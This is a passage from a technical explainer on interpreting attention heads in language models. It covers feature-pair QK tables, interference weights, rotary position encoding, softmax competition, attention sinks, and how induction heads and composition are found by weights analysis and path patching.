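Llama's numbers are much lower, and Liu and Deng suspect their method is the cause. Llama's dictionary has 32,768 features, twice as many as Gemma-2-9B's, so each key competes with more others, and several features may share a role that one feature fills in a smaller dictionary. In a real run only a few hundred features are active, so each key has far less competition. But a query specialist's top ten keys will also be missing from most texts, and the head then attends to something else, which the label "specialist" doesn't identify.

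Other findings suggest that the tables do reflect the models. In both Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls with a period of two layers, and Gemma-2 alternates between layers that attend within a local window and layers that attend to the whole text. Llama has no such alternation, and its number of specialists doesn't oscillate.

Liu and Deng also ran the models to test their labels. They took a text on which a query specialist was most active, removed the feature, and measured the change in the flagged head's attention by KL divergence (0 means no change). The median was between 0.010 and 0.246, depending on the layer. Removing a comparison feature active at the same place gave medians between 0.00004 and 0.0017. Removing a key hub changed the attention from later positions 9 to 37 times as much as removing a comparison feature.

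I trust the direction of this result more than its size. The decoder vectors of the specialist and comparison features had nearly the same length, but the specialist was at its peak activation and the comparison feature was merely active, so the test probably removed a larger vector for the specialist. The test also shows only that the feature affects attention in that head, not whether the head was attending to the keys that the table predicts.

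### A small example from Gemma 2

The table below shows example entries for head 7 in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, computed from the weights and from an SAE with about 16,000 features. A language model wrote the feature labels, which are shortened here.

| Query feature | Key feature | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| conditional phrases or questions | the same | 0.328 |
| legal terms and court proceedings | the same | 0.324 |
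| restaurant reviews | the same | 0.246 |
| quotation marks and apostrophes | restaurant reviews | −0.243 |
| key political figures | legal terms and court proceedings | 0.204 |
| mold removal and cleaning | numerical data and dates | 0.174 |
| user preferences or session management | restaurant reviews | 0.170 |

Among the head's largest entries, every positive one pairs a feature with itself, and the negative ones pair features for different subjects. A head like this would attend mostly to text of the same kind as the current token. Among pairs of different features, a link from politicians to court proceedings makes sense. Links from mold removal to dates, or from user sessions to restaurant reviews, are less plausible, though their entries are nearly as large. Poor labels may explain some of these links, and others may be entries that the model never uses.

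### Interference

Because of superposition, feature directions can't all be at right angles, and their overlap creates unwanted connections in the weights between features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these connections *interference weights*. For a head whose queries and keys have 64 numbers each, and a dictionary of 16,384 features, the QK table has about 268 million entries. The features' queries and keys determine every entry but contain only about 2.1 million numbers in total, so training can't change one entry without changing many others.

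A model doesn't need to set most feature-pair scores correctly. If two features never appear in the same text, the score between them never matters, and nothing in training keeps it small. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* points out that a pair may even score high because its features never occur together, since a model could save space by packing such queries and keys close to each other. The score also matters only if the key feature comes earlier in the text than the query feature. The same write-up notes that a table built from unit-length directions ignores how active the features usually are, so it can overrate a pair that is always weakly active and underrate one that is always strongly active.

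Olah and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them. The network needed only the weights linking each feature to itself, but many others were also nonzero. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the needed weights were large in both copies, but the other weights were unrelated between the two. In a more complicated version of the network, needed and unneeded weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them.

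*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic, found the same thing in a real but very small one-layer transformer. The researchers replaced its MLP with a transcoder and multiplied out all the weights connecting tokens, positions, features and output logits, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. They measured a weight's *effectiveness* by how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its *helpfulness* by how much the model's loss rises without it.

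In the clearest case, the model had to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" with "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" was to "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, this weight made the prediction worse whenever it had an effect. Its effectiveness was about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

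This weight connects a token directly to the output, outside the QK circuit. The researchers report that QK weights generally matter less to the output, but that their size, effectiveness and helpfulness are related in the same way. Helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Removing the least effective 70% of all the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of the loss), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Even so, the remaining helpful weights outnumbered the original model's parameters, so filtering out interference still leaves too many weights to read.

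The researchers also estimated effectiveness from about 537 million tokens of text. Having to run the model to learn which entries matter removes part of the appeal of reading weights. The computation grows with the square of the number of features, and Olah and colleagues fear that large models will need billions of features. They say they developed attribution graphs, which contain only features active on one prompt, mainly to avoid interference.

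### How position enters the score

The tables so far assign the same score to "Aunt" and "Sally" whether they are one token apart or a thousand. In real heads, the score also depends on distance, and the way the model encodes position determines how this appears in the weights.

Some models learn a vector for each position. Elhage and colleagues' models add this vector to the input of the queries and keys, so the expanded QK matrix gains rows and columns for positions. In the tiny Anthropic model, which has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a maximum length of 1,024, each head's matrix is 5,120 entries wide. A score is the sum of four entries: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. A head with strong position-with-position entries can give higher scores to tokens at a fixed distance. Elhage and colleagues found a few such heads, including one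 that attended either to the current token or to the one before it.

Most current open models use *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE) instead. Each head splits its query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to its position in the text. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, write the resulting score, again without the scaling factor, as

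$$s_{ij} = q_i^{\top} R^{\,j-i}\, k_j$$

Here $R$ is the rotation for one step. Applying the same rotation to the query and key leaves their dot product unchanged, so the score depends on their positions only through the difference $j-i$. In terms of the residual stream, the score is $x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R^{\,j-i} W_K x_j$. There is now a separate query-key matrix for each distance, and $W_{QK}$ is the one for distance zero.

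RoPE rotates the queries and keys inside the head, after the head has read the residual stream, and does not change the values. An SAE trained on the residual stream therefore won't find a feature that accounts for the rotation. Liu and Deng's formula also omits the rotation, although Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 use RoPE, so each entry in their matrix is the score that two features would get at distance zero.

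How wrong this is depends on which pairs of numbers an entry comes from, because each pair turns at its own speed. In the standard setup the fastest turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian. If the query and key arrows are one unit long and line up at distance zero, their contribution at other distances is the cosine of the angle:

| Distance in tokens | Fastest pair | Slowest pair |
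|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.995 |

An entry that comes mostly from slowly rotating pairs of dimensions holds at any distance in a short text, while one that comes mostly from the fastest pair changes sign within three tokens. Barbero and colleagues show that attention under RoPE need not fade with distance, although RoFormer, which introduced RoPE, presented it as a way to make attention fade. For any query and any distance, some key gets its highest score at exactly that distance.

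### Heads that attend by position

Barbero and colleagues found that in almost every layer of Gemma 7B, the queries and keys were largest in the slow pairs, which barely reflect distance and so suit matching by content. A few heads relied on the fastest pairs instead. In the first layer, head 5 always attended to the current token and head 8 to the previous one, apparently regardless of what the tokens were.

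Barbero and colleagues also worked out how a previous-token head can be built. Every token has the same key, and every query equals that key rotated back by one step. After RoPE, the query at each position lines up with the key one position earlier. Gemma's own heads came close to this construction. The feature table of such a head can't explain where it attends, because identical keys make every row flat and the preference for the previous token comes entirely from the rotation. Barbero and colleagues also prove that no head can learn this pattern without position encoding. In "ha ha ha ha", for example, all the keys would be equal, so all the scores would be too.

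As the table of cosines shows, a single pair turning by 1 radian per token nearly lines up again after six tokens, so a head that used only this pair would confuse the previous token with the one seven back. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) derives that a head with one speed must turn by at most $2\pi/n$ per token in a text of $n$ tokens. Real heads can avoid the problem by combining many speeds.

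Urrutia and colleagues also defined the distinction between position and content precisely. A head is *positional* on a text if its scores stay in place when the vectors at the earlier positions are shuffled, and *symbolic* if its scores move with the vectors. They proved that a head can be both only if it spreads its attention evenly. To measure real heads, they prompted Gemma-2-2B with 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. They then swapped blocks of the text and checked whether attention stayed in place or moved with the blocks. Heads in early layers tended to be positional and heads in late layers symbolic. Slow pairs were associated with symbolic behaviour and moderately fast pairs with positional behaviour.

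The fastest pairs often gave flat attention in this test. This seems to conflict with Gemma 7B's previous-token head, but the measure averages attention over whole blocks, which would blur a preference for a single token.

In a follow-up, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer model with one head per layer on two puzzles. In one, a number determined how many tokens to step back, and in the other, a letter determined which earlier pair of letters to jump to. The number puzzle needed both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter puzzle needed only symbolic ones. The positional heads used nearly the construction described above, with keys pointing one way and a different query angle for each number. Models solved the letter puzzle on much longer inputs than the number puzzle, which fits the limit on the angle, since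 a longer text leaves less room between neighbouring positions.

Many useful behaviours need both positional and symbolic information. Urrutia and colleagues showed in 2025 that no simple head that is purely positional or purely symbolic can find the *last* occurrence of a repeated symbol, but a head with two speeds, one of them zero, can. Gemma 7B has a head that attends to an apostrophe only from the token right after it, such as "m" in "I'm". From any other token, it attends to the beginning-of-text marker. A feature table for distance zero could show that this head responds to apostrophes, but not that the apostrophe must be exactly one token back.

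## Competition between positions

A complete and correct table of a head's scores, including the effect of distance, isn't enough to tell how much weight the head gives "Sally" in a particular text, because that weight also depends on the score of every other position the head could read from.

### Only differences between scores count

Dividing the weights of two key positions $j$ and $k$ cancels the denominator of the softmax:

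$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ik}}} = e^{\,s_{ij}-s_{ik}}$$

A position that scores 1 higher than another gets 2.72 times its weight, and one that scores 3 higher gets about 20 times. Adding a constant $c$ to every score in the row multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. The scores 2, 1 and 0 therefore give the same pattern as 102, 101 and 100, so we can't interpret a score of 2 without knowing the others.

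The derivative of the softmax shows how each weight responds to a small change in any score:

$$\frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial s_{ik}} = A_{ij}\,(\delta_{jk} - A_{ik})$$

Here $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j$ and $k$ are the same position and 0 otherwise. The derivative of a position's weight is positive with respect to its own score and negative with respect to every other score. In the running example, with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the first position's weight changes at a rate of 0.22 with its own score, −0.16 with the second score and −0.06 with the third. These rates sum to zero because raising all the scores by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged.

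Now raise the third score from 0 to 3 and leave the other two alone.

| Position | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Second | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Third | 0 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.67 |

The first position has lost almost two thirds of its weight, although its query, key and score have not changed. A full explanation of its score of 2 would be the same in both cases, so it can't account for the loss. The derivative predicts a loss of only 3 × 0.06 = 0.18, while the actual loss is 0.42.

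The same contribution to a score can also change the attention weight by very different amounts. A feature that adds 1 to a score can raise the weight from 0.27 to 0.50, or from 0.973 to 0.990. If a head already attends almost entirely to one position, removing that feature barely changes the pattern, so the feature looks unimportant.

### Explaining a contrast

The softmax depends only on differences, so the natural thing to explain is why a head prefers one position to another. Without position encoding, the difference is

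$$s_{ij} - s_{ik} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,(x_j - x_k)$$

Anything the two key positions have in common drops out. Take the version of the "Aunt Sally" text that also mentions "Uncle Bob". Suppose that a head gives "Sally" a score of 6, of which 4 comes from a feature for names and 2 from a feature for names of aunts. "Bob" gets 4 from the names feature, and "visiting" gets 0. The names feature is the largest part of Sally's score, but it does nothing to explain why the head prefers "Sally" to "Bob". That preference, a factor of 7.4 in weight, comes entirely from the aunt feature. Against "visiting", on the other hand, the names feature supplies two thirds of the difference. (With rotary embeddings, a shared feature cancels only approximately, because the two keys are rotated by different angles.)

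A position can also be compared with all its rivals at once:

$$\log \frac{A_{ij}}{1-A_{ij}} = s_{ij} - \log \sum_{k \neq j} e^{s_{ik}}$$

The last term acts like the score of one position that combines all the competing ones, and it grows with their number. A thousand positions with a score of 0 compete as strongly as one position with a score of 6.9.

Liu and Deng point out that keys compete for a query's fixed total of attention, but queries do not compete for a key. Some architectures, such as linear attention, do not fix this total. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) explains that linear attention keeps the dot product but drops the normalization, so past contributions accumulate without competing. In such a model, explaining a score would explain the weight.

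### The dispute over skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer transformer without MLPs as an ensemble of bigrams, which predict from the current token alone, and skip-trigrams, and said that anyone can read both off the weights. Some readers took this to mean that the model is mathematically equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams. Critics of that reading showed that it is false, using a language with only four strings:

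- ACQT
- ADQF
- BCQF
- BDQT

At Q, the model has to predict the last letter. No single earlier letter helps, because half the strings that contain A end in T, and the same is true of B, C and D.

Skip-trigrams can only add their contributions. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the amounts by which each earlier letter favours T over F when the current token is Q, and let $q$ be the contribution of Q itself. To get all four strings right, an ensemble needs

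$$a+c+q>0, \quad b+d+q>0, \quad a+d+q<0, \quad b+c+q<0$$

Adding the first two conditions shows that $a+b+c+d+2q$ is positive, and adding the last two shows that it is negative, so no set of skip-trigrams can meet all four.

A single attention layer with two heads can solve the task. These are their scores when attending from Q, and what they write after attending to each letter:

| Letter | Head 1 score | Head 1 writes | Head 2 score | Head 2 writes |
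|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | nothing | 100 | nothing |
| B | 100 | nothing | −100 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100 | nothing | −100 | nothing |

On "ACQ", head 1 gives A and Q almost no weight, so it attends to C and writes T, while head 2 attends to A and writes nothing. On "BCQ", head 1 attends entirely to B, and head 2 attends to C and writes F. The other two strings work the same way.

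Head 1's entries for C are a score of 0 and an output of T. Whether they have any effect depends on whether the text contains A or B, but the entries for C don't show this dependence. The critics also imagined a more natural case, in which a head that predicts related nouns in news articles might have no effect in Python files because it attends strongly to Python keywords and outputs nothing. Its noun entries wouldn't show this.

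Defenders of the framework accepted the example and described it as competition between skip-trigrams. They compared it to proteins, which bind to one another with fixed affinities. A protein with a high affinity can block one with a lower affinity, but the table of affinities is still correct, and readers only have to keep these second-order interactions in mind. The defenders said the word "independent" in the original paper referred to the heads, not to the skip-trigrams within a head, but conceded that they hadn't realized competition could produce behaviour like this. The critics conceded that the bigram table can be read from the weights and that skip-trigrams may describe trained language models fairly well, but they didn't know how useful that approximation would be.

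The two sides agree on the mathematics but differ on whether someone can understand a head without knowing what texts it sees. The full table of scores covers every possible text, but the reader still has to work out which positions get the most attention. A list of which tokens block which others in ordinary text is shorter, but it may fail on unusual text. This difference hardly matters on a single prompt, where an analyst can compute the whole row of scores, but it matters a great deal for rules meant to hold over all text, because those rules have to mention tokens that are absent.

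### Attend to A if present, otherwise B

Head 1 in the puzzle follows a priority rule: it attends to B if B is present and otherwise to C or D. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) list how often real heads use such rules as an open question. They had looked at one query and one key at a time, which would not reveal a rule that depends on competition among keys.

A head can implement the rule by scoring A's keys higher than B's, but the gap it needs grows with the length of the text. If A scores 5 higher than B, it gets 99.3% of the attention weight when the text has one of each, but only 13% when a thousand tokens score as high as B.

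Luger and colleagues found a head that works largely by suppression. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 185 sentences that listed five cities and said that all were in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. With the averages subtracted, a country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. The foreign city gets the most attention mostly because the head lowers the scores of the other four. Breaking the foreign city's score into parts would therefore reveal almost nothing about the country, since the explanation is in the other cities' scores. The pattern was much less consistent in ordinary text, where many of the head's examples didn't fit it.

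### The first token as a default

A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant to it. In that case, most of the weight often goes to the first token, which in many models is a special beginning-of-text marker. Researchers call a token that collects attention this way an *attention sink*. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Xiao and colleagues discovered sinks while trying to run models on very long texts by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. The models' predictions collapsed as soon as the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping just four of them in memory fixed the problem.

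One example is Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, which attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker by default. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) plots the lengths of some of the head's value vectors. The apostrophe's is the longest and the marker's is the shortest, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream when it attends to the marker.

Sinks take up a large share of all attention. Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. It was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels and found 60% of the attention on sinks, counted broadly to include newlines and the first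 64 positions of every 2,048-token passage. Oskin also found that, in the two layers tested, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the 64 most recent tokens damaged the model's predictions more than deleting the head. Apparently, putting weight on the sink keeps the head from contributing much to the output.

### Why softmax heads need a sink

Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require attention sinks. In the paper's task, one token is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, and at every other position it must output zero. Any one-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger.

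The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the head gives noticeable weight to an ordinary token at a position where it should output zero. That token's value vector must then be close to zero. But the head uses the same value vector at the trigger, where the output has to reflect what the token contains. This conflict doesn't arise for the first token in the sequence. It has no content that the output must reflect, so its value vector can be zero everywhere.

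Ran-Milo replaced the softmax with *ReLU attention*, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to 1. This model can solve the task exactly with no attention on the first token. Trained models behaved as predicted, with strong sinks under softmax and none under ReLU attention. The theorem is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Because the task is invented, the result shows that the sum-to-1 rule is enough to force a sink, but not that every sink in a real model arises this way.

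Barbero and colleagues propose a reason why having many quiet heads helps a model as a whole. Each attention layer averages information across positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions become too alike to be useful. Sinks slow this mixing. When they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model's vectors if they had removed the marker. They also trained small models on the same total amount of data but with texts of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer texts had many more.

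This account is compatible with Ran-Milo's, which concerns a single head, but is supported by less direct evidence. The small models all reached similar losses, so the experiment links sinks to long texts but doesn't measure how much worse a model would do without them. Another experiment removed the marker from a model that had always seen it in training. The share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to 0.05%, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. This shows that the model relied heavily on the marker, but any model may do badly when its input lacks something that was always present in training. Models trained without a fixed marker still formed sinks on whatever token came first.

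### What the sink does to an explanation

The first position is a convenient default because every later position can read from it, while its own vector never takes in anything from other tokens, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. If every text starts with the same marker, this vector is always the same. Its key is then constant, so the first token's score depends only on the query, apart from the effect of distance.

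The sink therefore sets a threshold that other positions have to exceed, and the query can change that threshold. Suppose the marker scores 6 and "Sally" scores 4, and ignore the other positions. "Sally" gets a weight of 0.12. If a feature at the query position lowers the marker's score by 4 and leaves the score for "Sally" unchanged, the weight on "Sally" rises to 0.88. That feature made the head attend to "Sally", but a list of the features behind the score for "Sally" would omit it.

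Models differ in how they give the first token its high score. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2-style models to three parts: a bias that the head adds to every query, the first MLP layer's transformation of the position vector, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other models lack at least one of these parts and still have sinks, so no single mechanism explains every sink.

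Some sinks do pass on information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, and found two kinds of sink with the same attention pattern. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so a head attending to them had almost no effect. Others had value vectors of normal length, and heads attending to them wrote nearly the same vector to every position in the image. Setting the value vectors to zero mattered for the second kind but hardly at all for the first.

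In a vision transformer, patches attend in both directions, so a sink can gather information about the whole image before passing it to other patches. A fixed marker at the start of a text can't attend to the tokens after it, so it passes on the same information in every text. Sinks later in a text, such as newlines, can gather information from earlier tokens, so an analyst has to check their values before dismissing them.

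Designers can also remove the need for a sink. *Gated attention* multiplies a head's output by a number computed from the input, so the head can output nothing regardless of where it attends. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists gating and changes to the softmax among the main remedies. In the vision transformers of Fesser and colleagues, gating eliminated the empty sinks but increased the number of broadcasting ones. Gating would make attention patterns easier to read, but the gate's value would also need explaining.

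### Finding what held a score down

Breaking a score into pairs of features accounts for competition in principle, because Kamath and colleagues can compute the contributions to the score at every key position, including the negative ones. They acknowledge that they have no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects, so someone has to look for them by hand. If 100 features are active at each position, a single query position in a 1,000-token text has 10 million pairs per head to search through.

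In the banana example, the heads that carry the edge for a correct colour get a positive contribution from the pair "yellow" and "banana" and a negative one from "red" and "banana". For the heads that respond to a wrong colour, the signs are reversed. When Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of both sets of heads, the correct-colour heads attended less to "banana", the wrong-colour heads attended more to it, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

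An analysis of a single prompt could easily miss the heads that inhibition has kept from attending. Analysts choose which scores to examine by looking for heads that carried an edge, and an inhibited head carries almost nothing, so it is never chosen. The researchers found both sets of heads by comparing a prompt about a yellow banana with one about a red banana.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the search with a method called ACC++. The method starts from one head attending to one position and splits what the head reads into many small signals, each written by one earlier component along one direction that the head's QK matrix responds to. It computes how much each signal contributes to the score of every key position, not just the attended one. It then ranks the signals by their effect on the attention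 weight after the softmax and removes them from the top down, recomputing the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. A signal can therefore rank highly because it lowers the scores of rival positions.

ACC++ ranks the signals using *integrated gradients*, which add up the derivative along a path from one value to another instead of taking it at a single point. In the three-position example, when the third score rose from 0 to 3, the derivative at the start predicted a loss of 0.18. Adding up the derivative along that path gives the true loss of 0.42.

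An earlier version of the method approximated the softmax with a linear formula and returned much larger graphs. For sentences in which Gemma-2 2B has to name the person receiving something, the average graph shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 components and 215 connections. Both versions meet a similar test, that removing the signals stops the head from attending, so the reduction suggests that many components in the old graphs had no real effect on where the heads attended.

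ACC++ still starts with a head that attends somewhere and traces the causes backwards. It can find a signal that helped "Sally" win by lowering the attention score for "Bob". But the method gives no reason to examine a head that would otherwise have attended to "Bob" and didn't, although this may be part of why the model answered "Sally".

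## Earlier heads that change where later heads attend

After the first layer, each head computes its queries and keys from a residual stream that already contains earlier heads' outputs. Explaining where a late head attends therefore often requires finding the earlier heads that shaped its scores. Elhage and colleagues call this dependence on earlier heads *composition*. In *query-composition*, an earlier head's output at the query position changes the later head's query. In *key-composition*, its output at a key position changes the key there. In *value-composition*, its output changes a value.

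Value-composition changes what the later head moves but not its attention pattern, because attention scores depend only on queries and keys. If one previous-token head copies what another previous-token head wrote, the information travels two positions, as if a single head had moved it. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, and its pattern is the product $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ of the two heads' patterns. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 9,504 possible pairs of an earlier and a later head.

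### What earlier heads add to a score

Take a head in the second layer of a model without MLPs. The vector at position $i$ is the token's embedding $e_i$ plus the sum $o_i$ of what the first-layer heads wrote there. Putting $x_i = e_i + o_i$ into the formula for the score gives four terms:

$$s_{ij} = e_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_j + o_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, o_j + o_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, o_j$$

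The first term is an entry in the table of token pairs, the second comes from query-composition, the third from key-composition, and the last from both. The number of terms grows quickly with depth. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small reads from 132 earlier heads, 11 MLP layers and the embedding. That is 144 sources, so each attention score has 144 × 144 = 20,736 terms.

### The induction head, step by step

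The best-known use of key-composition is the *induction head*, which attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Take the "Aunt Sally" prompt again, which ends at the second "Aunt" and has 14 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. (The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do something more complicated, so this is a simplified version.)

Let the residual stream hold four numbers. The first two record whether the current token is "Aunt" or "Sally", and the last two record whether the *previous* token was "Aunt" or "Sally". The embedding of "Aunt" is (1, 0, 0, 0), that of "Sally" is (0, 1, 0, 0), and those of all other tokens are zero.

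In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Sally" attends one position back and copies "Aunt" into the third slot. The vector at "Sally" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), which stands for "Sally, preceded by Aunt". In the second layer, the induction head's $W_{QK}$ has a 5 where the row for "current token is Aunt" meets the column for "previous token was Aunt", another 5 for the same combination with "Sally", and zeros elsewhere. The query at the second "Aunt" gives "Sally" a score of 5 and the other 13 positions a score of 0, so "Sally" has a weight of 0.92 after the softmax. The OV circuit then copies "Sally" and raises its logit.

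The token table for this head wouldn't explain why it attends to "Sally", since the entry for "Aunt" and "Sally" is 0. The whole score comes from the key-composition term. Without the previous-token head, all 14 positions would score 0 and "Sally" would get an attention weight of 0.07.

Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token, though they could not have learned from ordinary text which random token follows another. Real induction heads can also match more than one token. Anthropic's restatement of the framework in terms of features adds a second rule, under which a query preceded by Y matches a key that had Y two tokens back. This rule needs query-composition as well as key-composition.

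In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) observed this mechanism forming. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, according to one of a fixed set of random rules. When the set held more than about 94 rules, the model abruptly developed an induction head. In a simplified attention-only version, the second layer's scores have the four terms above, each with its own coefficient. Of these coefficients, only the one for key composition grew during training, and the first layer's attention to the previous symbol grew with it.

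With fewer rules, the first layer still learned to attend to the previous symbol, but the second layer attended broadly and averaged what it read to identify which rule was in use. So finding a previous-token head in a model doesn't show that a later head uses it for induction.

### Measuring composition from the weights

Elhage and colleagues looked for composition without running the model. Their key-composition score for an earlier head 1 and a later head 2 is

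$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F}$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is high when the later head builds its keys from the directions the earlier head writes to. The query-composition score replaces $W_{QK}^{2}$ with its transpose, and the value-composition score replaces it with $W_{OV}^{2}$. Random matrices also overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape. Most pairs of heads scored well below that average.

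In the "Aunt Sally" example, the raw score is 0.71. Multiplying the later head's $W_{QK}$ by −1 does not change the score, even though the head would then attend to "Sally" less than to any other token. A high score therefore shows that two heads are connected, but not what the connection does.

The diagram of these scores in the 2021 paper was also wrong. It showed substantial composition with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. The software behind it reordered the matrices in each product to save time, which is harmless for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm. For example, take

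$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The product $AB$ is all zeros, with a norm of 0, while $BA$ equals $A$, with a norm of 1.

The faulty calculation accidentally measured whether the later head builds its queries from the same directions that the earlier head copies from. Induction heads need this, so they stood out, while other kinds of composition disappeared from the diagram. In the corrected version, the link to the previous-token head remains, but two of the induction heads also depend on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Chris Olah, who wrote the software, later conceded that the team had misunderstood the induction heads in this model. He added that they had picked the model as the simplest example they could find and had always expected induction heads elsewhere to match longer sequences.

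A second test checks whether the connection matches identical tokens. The product $W_E^{\top} W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1} W_E$ is a table with a row for each query token and a column for each token that might precede the key. An induction head should have large positive numbers on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. The table is enormous, so the test uses its eigenvalues as a summary. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so a matching table should have mostly positive ones, whereas a random table has about as many negative as positive. All the induction heads in the two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both this table and their OV tables. Elhage and colleagues had chosen these heads partly for their large key-composition scores, but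 the test was not circular, because a large score gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues.

It can still mislead, because positive eigenvalues guarantee matching only on average. The table

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet a query for the first token scores −1 on the key it should match and 3 on the other.

Neither test uses the earlier head's attention pattern. A head that copied tokens in the same way but attended five positions back would get the same composition score and the same eigenvalues. Both tests also miss the earlier head's indirect effects through other components. In the full transformer that Gibson and colleagues trained, the second layer's queries and keys depended mainly on the first MLP layer, which a product of two heads' matrices leaves out.

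### Patching queries, keys and patterns

Running the model avoids these problems. *Patching* copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, which can separate the causes of a head's attention. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and then "Uncle Bob" and ends with "Aunt", and a head at the end attends to "Sally". An analyst can replace the head's query with its query from the same text ending in "Uncle". If attention moves to "Bob", the query carries the information about which relative to look for. Similarly, replacing only the keys with those from a prompt with "Uncle Sally" and "Aunt Bob" tests whether the keys carry the information about which name goes with which title.

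The analyst can also patch the attention pattern and leave the values unchanged. This measures how much of the change in the output comes from where the head attends, but doesn't show whether the query or the keys changed the pattern.

To find which earlier head supplied the query or key, one needs to patch a single connection. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced *path patching* for this purpose. It works in five steps:

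1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and record all the activations.
2. Set every head's output to its original value, except for the earlier head under test, which gets its output from the altered prompt.
3. Run the model on the original prompt with these outputs fixed, and recompute the MLP layers and layer normalisation.
4. Record the query, key or value that the later head would compute in this run.
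5. Run the original prompt once more with only that query, key or value replaced, let everything after it respond normally, and measure the change in the output.

Because the second step fixes the other heads, the earlier head can affect the later one only directly or through MLP layers.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

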